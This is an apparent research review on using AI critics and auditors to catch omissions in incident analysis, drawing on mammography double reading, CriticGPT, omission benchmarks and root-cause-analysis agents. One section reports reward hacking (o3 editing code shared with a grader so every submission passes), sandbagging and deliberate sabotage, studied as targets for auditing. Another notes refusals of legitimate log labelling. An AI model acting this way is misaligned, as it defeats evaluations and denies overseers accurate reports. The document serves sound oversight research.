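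In the experiment closest to incident review, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey put 201 employees and managers into groups of three and looked at whether they sought out information that favoured their preferred option. Groups whose members disagreed from the start did this less than groups that used devil's advocacy. Confidence explained an important part of the effect, which suggests that people who are less sure of an explanation look harder for evidence against it.

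### A standing devil's advocate in Israeli intelligence

Israel's military intelligence has had a unit for contesting its own assessments since 1974. The year before, it had misread Egyptian president Anwar Sadat's intentions, and Egypt's attack on Yom Kippur caught the country unprepared. Al Majalla reports that an investigation committee's recommendations led to the new unit, the Control Department, whose job was to check and contradict what other branches produced. Its nickname, Ipcha Mistabra, is Aramaic for "the opposite turned out to be true".

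On paper, the unit has the independence a critic needs. Its head, a colonel, reports to the director of military intelligence, not to the head of the research department, whose work the unit challenges. The unit is small and examines unlikely scenarios as well as common assumptions.

In September 2023, the prevailing assessment was that Israel had deterred Hamas. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* cites a report by the broadcaster Channel 12 that the unit's head challenged this view four times in one week. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations and the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering. He made this case in notes on 21 and 26 September, which he says went to all decision-makers in the military and the government. He repeated it at an annual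 assessment session on 26 September and at a weekly debate before the head of military intelligence the next day. Hamas attacked on 7 October, killing at least 1,195 people and abducting 251.

The story is weaker evidence than it first appears. It rests on a letter the officer wrote on 3 December, after the attack. His reported argument concerned Hamas's motives and gave no date, place or method of attack, so a commander who accepted it would still have had to guess what to prepare for. CTC Sentinel (2024) concludes that the attack probably resulted from several problems at both the political and intelligence levels, not one glaring failure.

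Even so, the unit gave the right people, in time, an alternative explanation that the assessment had left out, and the assessment still did not change. The unit was free to disagree because it was independent, but the people who had to judge its objection already held the view it disputed. Its mandate may also have made it easier to ignore. When a unit exists to argue the opposite, readers learn almost nothing from the fact that it disagrees and have only its evidence to go on. The unit's record may not have helped either, since one of its heads reportedly said in 2008 that its contrary assessments had seldom been right.

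Sincere warnings backed by specific evidence were also dismissed. IDA, an American defence research institute, quotes an email that a sergeant in Unit 8200, another part of military intelligence, sent to senior officers shortly before the attack. The sergeant, whom nobody had appointed to dissent, warned that a Hamas plan no longer existed only on paper. A lieutenant colonel answered the sergeant's warnings with "It sounds imaginary to me."

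### What a second radiologist adds

Many European breast screening programmes have two people read each woman's mammograms to decide whether to recall her for further tests. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, followed 99,013 examinations in the south of the Netherlands. Neither reader knew the other's verdict, and the programme recalled a woman if either reader recommended it.

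The first readers recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The second readers recalled another 612 women and found 82 more cancers, which raised the number of cancers found by 13%. Each extra cancer came with about 6.5 false alarms, compared with 3.8 for each cancer the first readers found. A second reader's additional findings normally include a higher share of false alarms, because the first reader has already found most of the obvious cases.

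The Dutch data also allow an estimate of marginal recall. The second readers found 82 cancers that the first readers had missed. Both readers missed another six, which were found because the person taking the images objected, and 162 that appeared before the next screening round. The second readers therefore found 33% of the 250 known cancers that the first readers missed. The real figure is probably somewhat higher, because some of the later cancers may not have been visible at the time of screening.

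Two details make the benefit less certain. The additional cancers were more often low-grade (59% of the invasive ones, compared with 40% of the first readers'), and some might never have harmed the patient. Coolen and colleagues also point out that the first readers knew a colleague would check the same images. They might have read differently if they had been working alone.

### Whether the second reader should see the first verdict

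*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared blind and sighted second readers using records of 1,119,191 women in England. When the first reader had recalled a woman, second readers disagreed 38.6% of the time if they could not see that decision and 33.0% if they could. Seeing a colleague's positive finding evidently made readers less willing to reject it.

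When the first reader had found nothing, however, seeing that verdict made almost no difference to the second reader. For women at their first screening, second readers wanted a recall in 2.33% of these cases when they could not see the verdict and 2.32% when they could. Blind reading therefore helped second readers challenge the first reader's claims but apparently did not help them find what the first reader had overlooked, which is the main job of a critic. The number of cancers found was also about the same either way.

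This comparison was not randomised. First readers also recalled fewer women where the second reader was blind, so the screening centres must have differed in other ways. An earlier Dutch study by Klompenhouwer and colleagues examined a programme that recalled women whenever the readers disagreed. Blind double reading caught 83% of cancers, compared with 76% for sighted reading, but it also led to more biopsies on healthy women. There is thus some evidence for blind reading, but the largest data set doesn't confirm that it reduces omissions.

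A smaller experiment also suggests that a second reader who sees the first reader's verdict can still find what the first reader missed. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, showed second readers the marks that a radiologist or an AI system had made. In 52 readings the first reader had missed a cancer, and the second found it in 20 of them (38%). The sample contained 95 cancers in 220 women, so the readers had more reason for suspicion than in ordinary screening.

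### Who settles the disagreements

When readers disagree about a mammogram, a programme can recall the woman automatically, let the readers or a larger group discuss the case, or ask a third reader to decide. The Dutch programme in Coolen's study chose automatic recall. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* (2009) reports that, for eight radiologists, consensus reading would have found 37 more cancers than single reading, with 148 more referrals. Two breast specialists found 25 of the 37 cancers that only the second reader detected, so the benefit depended greatly on who that reader was.

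In England, 13 of the centres in Cooper's data used a third reader to settle disagreements and 33 used a group. Some centres also reviewed cases where both readers wanted a recall. First readers alone would have recalled 58,863 women and found 8,783 cancers. With a second reader and arbitration, the programme recalled 45,768 women (22% fewer) and found 9,656 cancers (10% more).

| What happened to disagreements | Source | Change in cancers found | Change in false alarms |
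| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic recall | Coolen and colleagues | +82 | +530 |
| Consensus | *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* | +37 | +111 |
| Third reader or group | Cooper and colleagues | +873 | −13,968 |

The comparison in each row is with the first reader alone. The programmes differ in size and recall rate. English first readers recalled over 5% of women and Dutch first readers 3%, so the English arbitrators had more false alarms to remove. Some of the arbitrators' mistakes are also missing from the records. If they dismiss a correct finding, nobody does the biopsy, and the cancer counts as undetected for everyone, including the reader who spotted it. The English gain of 873 cancers is therefore probably a little too high.

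### AI as the other reader

Studies of AI in screening show what happens when the second reader is a machine and people decide what to do with its findings. The largest randomised trial, MASAI in Sweden, assigned 105,915 women to screening with AI support or to ordinary double reading, and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 with double reading, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026). HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports that fewer cancers appeared between screening rounds in the AI group, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76. But MASAI isn't the most useful trial here, because its results can't show how much an extra reader contributed. The AI both decided which women needed two radiologists and helped the radiologists detect cancers.

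In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) took past screening records of 45,602 women in London, replaced the second reader's verdict with that of a Google system, and had pairs of human readers settle the cases that needed arbitration. Because they knew which women developed cancer over the following 39 months, they could check decisions to dismiss a finding as well as decisions to recall a woman.

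Before arbitration, the first reader or the AI had flagged 32.4% of the cancers that would appear before the next screening, compared with 15.4% for two human readers. After arbitration, the figures were 8.8% and 5.9%, so the AI group lost almost three-quarters of these early detections. Overall, the process with AI performed about as well as the one with two people.

The arbitrators overruled 93 recalls that the AI had got right. Xi and Golden (2026), writing for Google, which built the system, conclude in *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* that researchers should work on experts' trust in the AI and on making its results easier to understand. Those issues explain only part of the problem. Warren and colleagues knew where the cancer was in 84 of the 93 cases, and in 36 of these the AI had marked the wrong place. An arbitrator who looked there and saw healthy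 tissue had a good reason to reject the recall, and could hardly be expected to notice that it was correct.

Arbitration was also very useful. The rates that Warren and colleagues report imply that it removed about 3,900 false alarms in the AI group and lost about 117 cancers, or 33 false alarms avoided per cancer lost. But it took more work, as the number of cases for arbitration rose by 53% across the two centres and by 142% at the one that arbitrated only disagreements.

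Other studies added AI to two human readers instead of replacing one. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, tried this with 15,356 women in Germany. Adding the AI led to the detection of ten more cancers, a gain of 9.5%, and to 149 more recalls. The AI did especially well on lobular cancers, finding 13 of 14, while the average reader found half. But the nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were all of a lower-risk type, and it missed four of a more aggressive type that people caught. In a British study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple workflow settings*, an additional AI reader sent 1,345 cases for human review, of which 55 led to a recall and 11 to a cancer diagnosis. Reviewers had to look at 122 cases for each extra cancer, although most reviews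 took no longer than a routine reading. A stricter threshold would have cut the reviews to 896 and still found ten of the 11 cancers.

People treat AI findings differently from human findings. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* gives figures from ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study in which a panel discussed every case that a radiologist or the AI had flagged. The panel recalled 14.2% of the women whom only one radiologist had flagged, and 3.4% of those recalled had cancer. It recalled 4.6% of the women whom only the AI had flagged, and 22% of those recalled had cancer. The panel seems to have wanted much stronger evidence before acting on the AI's findings. Whether it was too strict depends on how many of the women it dismissed later develop cancer, which the investigators planned to check.

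Extra suspicion can also help. In Sossavi and colleagues' experiment, second readers were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong opinion from the AI as one from a colleague, and they corrected more errors when they knew who had made the first reading. But they also dismissed 13 of the AI's correct findings.

### What carries over to AI critics

An AI critic's new claims will probably be less reliable than the primary analysts' claims, for the same reason as in screening. Human experts with a narrow question, good images and years of practice found only about a third of the known cancers that a colleague had missed, so it would take strong evidence to expect much more from a critic reading messy logs. The choice of adjudicator can matter as much as the choice of critic. In England, second readings with arbitration detected more cancers and produced fewer false alarms, while in Warren's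 study arbitration discarded most of what the AI had found early.

These numbers don't transfer to incident review. A radiologist answers the same yes-or-no question thousands of times a year, and follow-up eventually shows whether most of those answers were right. The people running a screening programme can therefore learn that their threshold is too low or that one reader is unusually good. Incidents are rarer and differ from one another, and often no later event reveals what a review missed. Double reading also relies on two people with separate training and experience, whereas a critic may be a second copy of the analyst's model.

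The experiments on dissent are harder to apply to critic agents, because much of the benefit came from disagreement making people in a group less confident and freer to doubt the majority. A language model isn't under social pressure from colleagues, and the experiments didn't test whether one model gives another's objection less weight when the objection is labeled as assigned.

Human readers of the critic's output, however, know that it was instructed to object, just as Israeli commanders knew that the Control Department's job was to object. If the critic must always return three problems, readers have little reason to take any one of them seriously. Its objections are more informative if it is allowed to answer "I found nothing" and sometimes does.

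## Controlled experiments with AI critics

OpenAI began testing language models as critics to help the people who rate a model's answers during training. If these raters miss a flaw, the model can learn to repeat it.

### Helping people find flaws

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to imitate critiques that people had written of summaries. Each summary covered one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. Participants had to list as many flaws in a summary as they could. Some also saw eight critiques from a model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore.

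With the model's help, people listed about 50% more flaws. The largest increase was in complaints about coverage, meaning that the summary left out something important, and most of the model's own critiques were of this kind. That is promising for a critic that looks for omissions, but the setting was easy. The passages ran to at most 3,840 tokens, so the model always had the whole source as input. Participants were also told to read only as much of the passage as they needed, which left more for the model to find.

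People with AI help might list more flaws only because they accept bad suggestions. To check this, Saunders and colleagues used summaries whose writers had hidden a flaw and recorded what it was. Participants found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The writers judged 71% of the critiques from assisted participants valid, compared with 73% from unassisted ones, so people found more flaws with help without becoming noticeably less accurate.

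The measurements also suggest that the models could recognise some answers as flawed without naming the flaw, and the gap between recognising and naming flaws did not clearly shrink in larger models. A critic that returns no findings may therefore still have detected signs of a flaw that it did not report.

### CriticGPT

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) studied an AI critic of computer code called CriticGPT. This GPT-4 model received a programming question and ChatGPT's answer, and returned comments on quoted passages of the code.

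OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle mistakes into code written by ChatGPT, so that the bugs would be known in advance. After inserting each bug, the contractor described it as if they had just caught it in a code review. Contractors also had to confirm that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI did not strictly enforce this requirement, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

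OpenAI trained CriticGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method it had used for ChatGPT. Contractors compared and rated several critiques of the same code. A reward model learned to predict those ratings, and CriticGPT then learned to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. The inserted bugs were very important because raters agreed much more often on whether a critique had caught a particular bug than on its overall quality. Critics trained only on unaltered code did far worse.

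The human reviewers in the comparison had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each example. CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than they did, and so did ordinary ChatGPT with a suitable prompt. Raters preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on code with inserted bugs, and preferred CriticGPT's 63% of the time on code with naturally occurring bugs. McAleese and colleagues attribute the reviewers' weaker results mainly to their writing fewer comments, and partly to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries. They think some people could surely beat the models, but these were the reviewers OpenAI actually used.

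### Bugs caught and bugs invented

A critic can catch more bugs simply by writing more comments. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, and that models that reported more nonexistent bugs also caught more real ones.

They built a search procedure to control this. It repeatedly forced CriticGPT to quote another piece of the code and comment on it, which produced 28 candidate critiques for each answer. It then chose the one with the highest value of

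reward model's score + length bonus × number of quoted passages

A larger bonus produces longer critiques that miss fewer serious problems but contain more false or trivial ones. A designer can therefore adjust this tradeoff without retraining the critic. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance was best, because that depends on what happens to the critiques afterwards. For an incident-review team, the best balance depends on how much time the adjudicator has.

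The study also tested teams of a person and CriticGPT, in which the person started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. The teams wrote more comprehensive critiques than people working alone and invented fewer bugs than CriticGPT alone, though still more than unaided people. At the same rate of spurious claims, the teams' critiques were more comprehensive than CriticGPT's at any setting, but they weren't more comprehensive than those CriticGPT wrote at its usual setting. Raters preferred the teams' critiques to unaided human ones 60% of the time, about as often as they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to unaided human ones.

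How reviewers used the comments helps explain this. They often kept a comment unchanged or deleted it, and less often added one of their own. In effect, they judged the comments instead of reviewing independently. An engineer who starts from a critic's list will probably do the same, so a team that wants the engineer's own findings should collect them before showing the list.

CriticGPT could also find problems that people had missed. OpenAI ran it on training answers, most of them not code, that one contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers a substantially lower rating only 6% of the time. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the first covers only answers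 in which CriticGPT reported a problem, and its critique may have swayed the contractor.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports the same trade-off. An AI judge reviewed 300 clinical texts, 156 of which contained a physician-labelled error. All the errors were wrong statements, not omissions. Telling the judge to check for completeness as well as accuracy raised the share of faulty texts it flagged from 87.8% to 96.8%, and the share of correct texts it flagged from 52.8% to 72.9%. The judge flagged texts more readily but was no better at telling faulty texts from correct ones.

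### Noticing what is missing

CriticGPT had to attach each comment to existing code. It could still point out a missing safety check by commenting on the line that needed it, but when an incident report leaves out a fact, a critic has nothing to quote.

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models notice deletions. The researchers removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and pull requests (proposed changes to software), then gave a model both the original and the shortened version and asked it to list the missing lines. An ordinary program can do this perfectly. The documents were short, averaging about 5,000 tokens for the two versions combined.

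The table shows some of the results as F1 scores, in per cent. The score falls when a model misses a deleted line or lists a line that is still there. "Gaps marked" means that the researchers put a visible marker wherever they had removed a line.

| Model | Poems | Number sequences | Pull requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 |
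| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.5 | 91.4 | 35.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gaps marked | 87.4 | 97.7 | 64.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.2 | 45.0 | 31.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, gaps marked | 50.4 | 59.2 | 46.8 |

Models were far better at detecting added lines than deleted ones. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from Harry Potter, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 4 Maverick all scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on pull requests.

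Fu and colleagues attribute the difference to attention, a mechanism in transformers, the design behind these models. Attention lets a model draw on any position in the text while it processes another. It can pick out an inserted line, which occupies positions in the text, but a deleted line leaves nothing to attend to. The improvement with marked gaps fits this explanation. However, the markers also show where each deletion is and how many there are, which would help under almost any explanation. Claude still scored only 64.9% on pull requests with every gap marked, so something else must be making that task hard too.

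Having models write out their reasoning before answering improved scores by only 7.9% on average and used about 8,000 extra tokens per task, more than the two documents contained. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. If that carries over to incident reports, nearly complete reports are the hardest to check.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier. AbsenceBench's website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still ranks Gemini 2.5 Flash first, with an average of 71.2%. Its top four scores all belong to 2025 models, so it is a poor guide to what current models can do.

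A related task shows a small sign of improvement. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (2026) removed an investor's residency from a profile that a model needed to answer a financial question. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the figure for a resident in 20 of 20 runs and never mentioned the gap. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, working as agents, looked up the missing fact without prompting in all 20 runs. But a model working through a calculation will reach the step that needs the missing fact, whereas an incident report can read perfectly well with a fact missing.

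### Omissions in medical notes

The main experiment by Fox and colleagues is much closer to incident review. Some doctors use AI "scribes" that draft a note from a recorded consultation, and a second model, the judge, checks the note against the transcript for problems. Fox and colleagues built 293 notes that each lacked one fact, such as an allergy, and 202 that each contained one added or altered statement. They used 112 complete notes for comparison.

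One test checked whether a judge scored a flawed note lower than the complete version. Guessing would succeed half the time. Across eight designs, the judges succeeded 79% to 94% of the time when the flaw was an added or altered statement, and 50% to 63% when it was an omission.

In practice a judge sees only one version of a note and has to decide whether to flag it. These are the results for omissions:

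| Method | Flagged notes with an omission | Flagged complete notes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes/no verdict on accuracy and completeness, asked once | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| The same, asked eight times | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Score from 0 to 10, asked eight times | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| List the facts, then check each one (several calls) | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| List the facts, then check each one (one call, with reasoning) | 36.9% | 6.2% |

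The judges in the first three rows flagged incomplete notes only slightly more often than complete ones, and asking them eight times barely helped. In a separate test on another judge, the prompt's wording made a modest difference. Deleting an instruction that omissions were not errors did not help, but adding an explicit instruction to report omissions raised detection from 13.1% to 25.6% without increasing false alarms. This suggests that a critic's prompt should explicitly ask for omissions.

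The last two methods replace the open question "is anything missing?" with a series of closed ones. They list the facts in the transcript, then check whether the note contains each one. The version with several calls makes its list before it receives the note, keeps about 38 facts per consultation and names the missing fact when it raises a flag. An automatic prompt optimiser wrote the single-call version, which costs between a tenth and a third as much.

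This suggests a way to combine a blind critic with one that reads the reports. In the invented migration incident, the critic would first read the logs and list the row-count warning, the agent's delete permission and the records without a backup. It would then open the analysts' reports and look for each item. The reports couldn't influence the list, and the critic would still focus on what the analysts missed.

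The main concern is then the quality of the list. When Fox and colleagues tested their extraction step on consultations they had invented, it recovered 646 of the 650 facts they had written down, but most agent logs are far longer than a consultation. The list also needs to be filtered, since a crude version of the method, with about 62 unfiltered facts per consultation, flagged 98.7% of the complete notes.

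Even the better method missed nearly two-thirds of the notes with an omission. Fox and colleagues chose the thresholds for both methods after seeing the results, which helped both methods' scores, and those thresholds did not carry over to notes from real products. No method worked well when the missing fact could still be found elsewhere in the note, for instance when a finding was gone from the examination section but the diagnosis still referred to it. Fox and colleagues use one of the judges they tested in their own production evaluation, so they have a commercial interest in the subject, although that judge did poorly in their results.

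The judges in the first three rows ran without reasoning, so they probably did worse than a critic given ample room to reason would. When Fox and colleagues repeated one of the open-question designs with a Gemini model whose reasoning could not be switched off, it flagged about 20% of the notes with omissions and at most 3.6% of the complete ones. The version with several calls performed about as well.

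People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of both the omissions and the factual errors. The task was different, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it gives some reason to have a person check for omissions in particular, since the omissions people miss may overlap less with those the models miss.

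### Checking items and listing them

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in a much simpler task. A model saw a short list of words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". It either judged the words one at a time or listed all the words that fitted the rule. The smallest model tested had an F1 score of 0.60 when judging and 0.26 when listing. The largest scored 0.77 and 0.48, so listing improved with model size but still scored lower than judging.

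The researchers also had models review answer keys containing planted mistakes. The models detected wrongly included items six to seven times as often as missing ones. Some of those detections were luck, because models also object to correct keys. Subtracting these false alarms leaves detection rates of 0.30 for wrongly included items and 0.09 for missing ones, and the second rate is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

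When Chen and colleagues asked the models to write the rule as a short program instead of listing the words, the scores rose to about 0.99. Reasoning also closed almost all of the gap for GPT-5.1 on this task. Nobody can write a program that returns every material fact about an incident, but some parts of a review do have an exact rule, such as "every table the agent deleted from" or "every command that returned an error". For those, the critic should write a query and compare its output with the report, because a list from memory is likely to be incomplete.

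Chen and colleagues also point out that a review that only removes items makes this imbalance worse. Reviewers readily strike out items that don't belong but rarely notice missing ones, so the errors that remain are even more skewed towards omissions. The same could happen to an incident report if the critic can only delete unsupported claims.

### Auditors that read raw transcripts

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested how well models audit agent transcripts, which are closer to the material of an incident review. The models were GPT-5, GPT-5 nano, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The transcripts came from MALT, a dataset of agents working on METR's test tasks that METR released in October 2025. Human reviewers had labelled some of the transcripts for misbehaviour.

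Hall and Thompson measured how much misbehaviour each auditor caught when it wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless transcripts. The strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking, where an agent cheats to get a good score on its task. In one case, OpenAI's o3 edited a function in a software package that its program shared with the grader, so that every submission would pass. All the auditors identified this as cheating, perhaps partly because o3 had explained the trick in its reasoning.

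The strongest auditors caught around 80% of sandbagging cases, in which an agent deliberately hides what it can do. To catch more of the difficult cases, Hall and Thompson had to accept more false alarms. At a 5% false-positive rate, 100,000 harmless transcripts would produce 5,000 false alarms. They conclude that these auditors are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not good enough where someone must catch nearly every case.

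Two newer Claude models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to label the logs. Hall and Thompson think a different prompt would probably have worked, but they wanted to stay close to METR's original. A pipeline with a critic needs to handle refusals explicitly, because if the software records a refusal as zero findings, the report will appear to have passed a review that never happened.

Anthropic describes a smaller test in which a person and an auditing agent together examined five models. They identified all three that were overtly trying to sabotage their work and flagged neither of the two benign ones. Coin tosses would get all five right about once in 32 attempts, so this is decent evidence that the pair could detect overt sabotage. It does not show how much the agent contributed, or how well either would detect a saboteur that tried to hide.

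These tests resemble the work of a blind critic with a narrow question. The auditors read the logs themselves and looked for types of misconduct that the researchers had named in advance, and the logs contained the evidence. They had no analysts' reports to review. An auditor that recognises cheating in a transcript might still fail to notice that a colleague's summary leaves it out, just as the medical judges often failed to notice missing facts.

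### A critic or another analysis

The money for a critic could instead buy another independent analysis. The earlier formula for marginal recall, r(1 − φ), roughly estimates how much of what the first analysis missed the second would find. If each analysis has a recall of 50% and their errors correlate at 0.4, the second finds 30% of what the first missed. A critic that costs the same should find more than that, without making many more false claims.

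Saunders and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind, but it tested improving summaries rather than finding facts. One method generated several critiques of a summary, picked the best and revised the summary to address it. Another generated several revisions without critiques and kept the best. With roughly equal computing, the revisions without critiques seemed to do at least as well, and the researchers concluded that critiques "may not be competitive" under that condition.

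McAleese and colleagues gave contractors two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one correct and one faulty, and asked which was correct. Critiques from an early version of the critic, which did not use the search procedure, made no significant difference. The researchers suspect this was because they had generated many solutions to find a pair that was hard to tell apart, but only one critique for each solution. A single critique produced with little effort may also not be enough to check an investigation that took much more work.

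More recent results favour an extra reading with a specific purpose. Fox and colleagues' single structured call flagged 36.9% of notes with omissions, while the best open-ended judge flagged 8.3% after eight calls, with about the same false-alarm rate. Raj and colleagues found that telling a model to look for unread evidence improved its diagnosis more than running three further analyses and taking a vote. These comparisons don't use exactly equal amounts of computation, since Fox and colleagues' structured call had a large allowance for reasoning and the eight simpler calls had none.

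Neither comparison is quite fair to repeated analysis either. Fox and colleagues averaged the eight answers and Raj and colleagues took a majority vote, so a fact that only one reader noticed could be lost. Pooling the findings from the extra analyses would give a stronger baseline for judging the critic.

A proper test would start from incidents with a known list of facts and a set of analysts' reports. One arm would add a critic, and the other would add a blind analyst with the same token limit and adjudicator. The researchers would count the true new facts and the false claims in each arm. Without such a result, the best guess is that the extra reader's task matters more than whether it is called a critic. A critic given a list of unread files has a good chance of beating another general analysis, but one asked only "what is missing?" may well do worse.

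### What planted errors can show

Nearly all this evidence comes from errors that researchers planted. Planting errors lets researchers measure recall and compare two critics fairly, since both face the same errors. The results are much less reliable for predicting how many natural omissions a critic will find.

The choice of errors can bias the result in either direction. Musa and colleagues objected that planted defects can be too easy, but the bugs inserted for CriticGPT were harder for people to catch than naturally occurring ones, and more severe, because contractors had looked for bugs that a critic would sometimes miss. McAleese and colleagues also found that one version of CriticGPT had learned not to report types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. Their naturally occurring bugs were also a biased sample, because a person had already caught each of them once, and neither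 set included bugs that everyone had missed.

Clean deletions are also unusual. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a medical note, 44% of their attempts failed, mostly because the fact remained in some form or the note no longer read naturally. Real documents repeat facts, and more than half of the most important ones appeared more than once. An incident report that mentions a missing backup in its timeline but not in its impact section has a similar partial omission, the type judges found hardest.

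False alarms are also difficult to count, because counting them requires a report that is actually complete. Fox and colleagues checked 98 notes written by clinicians and found at least one material discrepancy with the transcript in every note. A critic's objection to a supposedly complete report may therefore be right.

The most serious problem for incident review is that a seeded omission is a fact that at least one analyst noticed, while a natural omission is one that the analysts overlooked. The earlier example, in which each reader found 90% of the easy facts and 20% of the hard ones, shows how large the effect could be. The first reader finds 11 facts on average, nine of them easy. If a researcher deletes one of the 11 at random, a second reader who goes through the evidence will find it 77% of the time. But the second reader will find only 28% of the facts that the first reader missed.

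A team that tests its critic on seeded omissions should therefore treat the score as an upper limit, unless it deliberately chose facts that are hard to find. Past incidents are a better source of test cases. If a later investigation found something the original review missed, the team can give the critic the original evidence and reports and see whether it finds the same thing. Real analysts overlooked the finding in every such case, though there will be fewer of these cases and they exclude anything still undiscovered.

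## Comparisons on real and simulated system failures

Root cause analysis is the search for the cause of a system failure. Several research groups have given this work to AI agents, using real or simulated failures with known causes. Their studies show what primary analysts get wrong, which is what a critic has to catch. They also show whether adding agents improves the diagnosis, though most of the added agents are analysts rather than critics.

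### How primary analysts go wrong

*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell et al., 2026) reports 48,000 simulated diagnoses on two cloud applications. Both applications consist of many small, interdependent services, so a fault in one often causes errors in another several steps away. Each run had a single fault. The model received alerts drawn from logs, performance measurements and records of calls between services. It also had either a map of the system or tools for exploring it. It had to give three ranked explanations.

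The models did badly. The best one overall, a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 3, included the right location and type of fault among its three explanations in at most 36% of runs on the smaller application and 9% on the larger one.

The researchers identified 16 kinds of reasoning failure in a sample of 170 outputs. They then used GPT-5 to look for these failures in 3,073 runs, and it found about five per run. The table describes six of the 16 kinds. Its right-hand column follows from the definitions and isn't from the study.

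| Failure | What the agent does | What a critic needs to see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anchoring | Settles on one explanation early and neglects others | The evidence for other explanations |
| Unrevised claim | Keeps a claim that later evidence contradicts | What the agent's later searches returned |
| Arbitrary choice of evidence | Relies on some alerts and ignores others without a systematic reason | The full list of alerts |
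| Stalling | Repeats its plans or reasoning without progress | The record of the agent's work |
| Fabricated evidence | Cites an alert or log entry that doesn't exist | The report and the evidence |
| Confused source | Blames the component that noticed the problem | How the components depend on one another |

The first four failures were the clearest signs of a wrong diagnosis. Runs with any one of them were correct at least 15 percentage points less often than runs without it, a relative drop of at least 45%.

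The most common failures included fabricated evidence, evidence too weak for the conclusion, causes that came after their supposed effects, and unsupported causal links. A critic can catch many of these by comparing each claim with the evidence. But a report can cite its evidence correctly and still blame the wrong component, because the analyst never considered another one.

These figures don't show how much a critic would help. Difficult incidents could cause both anchoring and wrong answers, in which case removing the anchoring would fix only some of the errors. Riddell and colleagues suggest critique as one possible remedy but did not test it. They tested only open models with 3 to 104 billion parameters, so more capable models may fail less often or in other ways.

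Leaving out the alerts about calls between services often made the models more accurate. These alerts were numerous and noisy, and the models focused on them and gave too little weight to other connections, such as which services shared a machine. A critic that rereads all the evidence could have the same problem.

A diagnosis can also be right but too vague to use. For *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) collected 950 incident reports published by five cloud services, including GitHub and Microsoft Azure. They removed sentences that gave away the cause and asked models to work it out from the title and a summary. They then assessed by hand 375 answers from three models on 125 incidents. Of these, 99 were correct, but 90 of the 99 left out details and only seven matched the real cause precisely. The models declined to answer for lack of evidence in just 16 cases.

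These models had no logs to search, so the figures probably overstate how often an investigating agent would leave out details. A critic with only the same summary could object that "a problem with the backend" is vague, but it would have to send someone back to the evidence to find the configuration change that caused the problem.

### Twelve incidents with driverless trucks

Volvo's workflow for its mining trucks is partly a response to the anchoring that Riddell and colleagues found. The workflow has an assessor but no critic that looks for gaps, so testing it measures how well several isolated analysts perform.

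Seegers and colleagues chose 12 solved incidents and restored the trucks' software to its state just before each fix, so that the agents couldn't look up the answer. They compared the workflow with a single agent that had the same model (Claude Sonnet 5), tools and code. Each produced three ranked explanations and named the code involved. The researchers then compared that code with the code engineers had changed to fix the fault.

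| | Several analysts | Single agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty module among the top three explanations | 11 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Faulty file among the top three | 10 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Faulty function among the top three | 6 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Faulty file in the first explanation | 8 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Median cost per incident | $8.69 | $0.94 |

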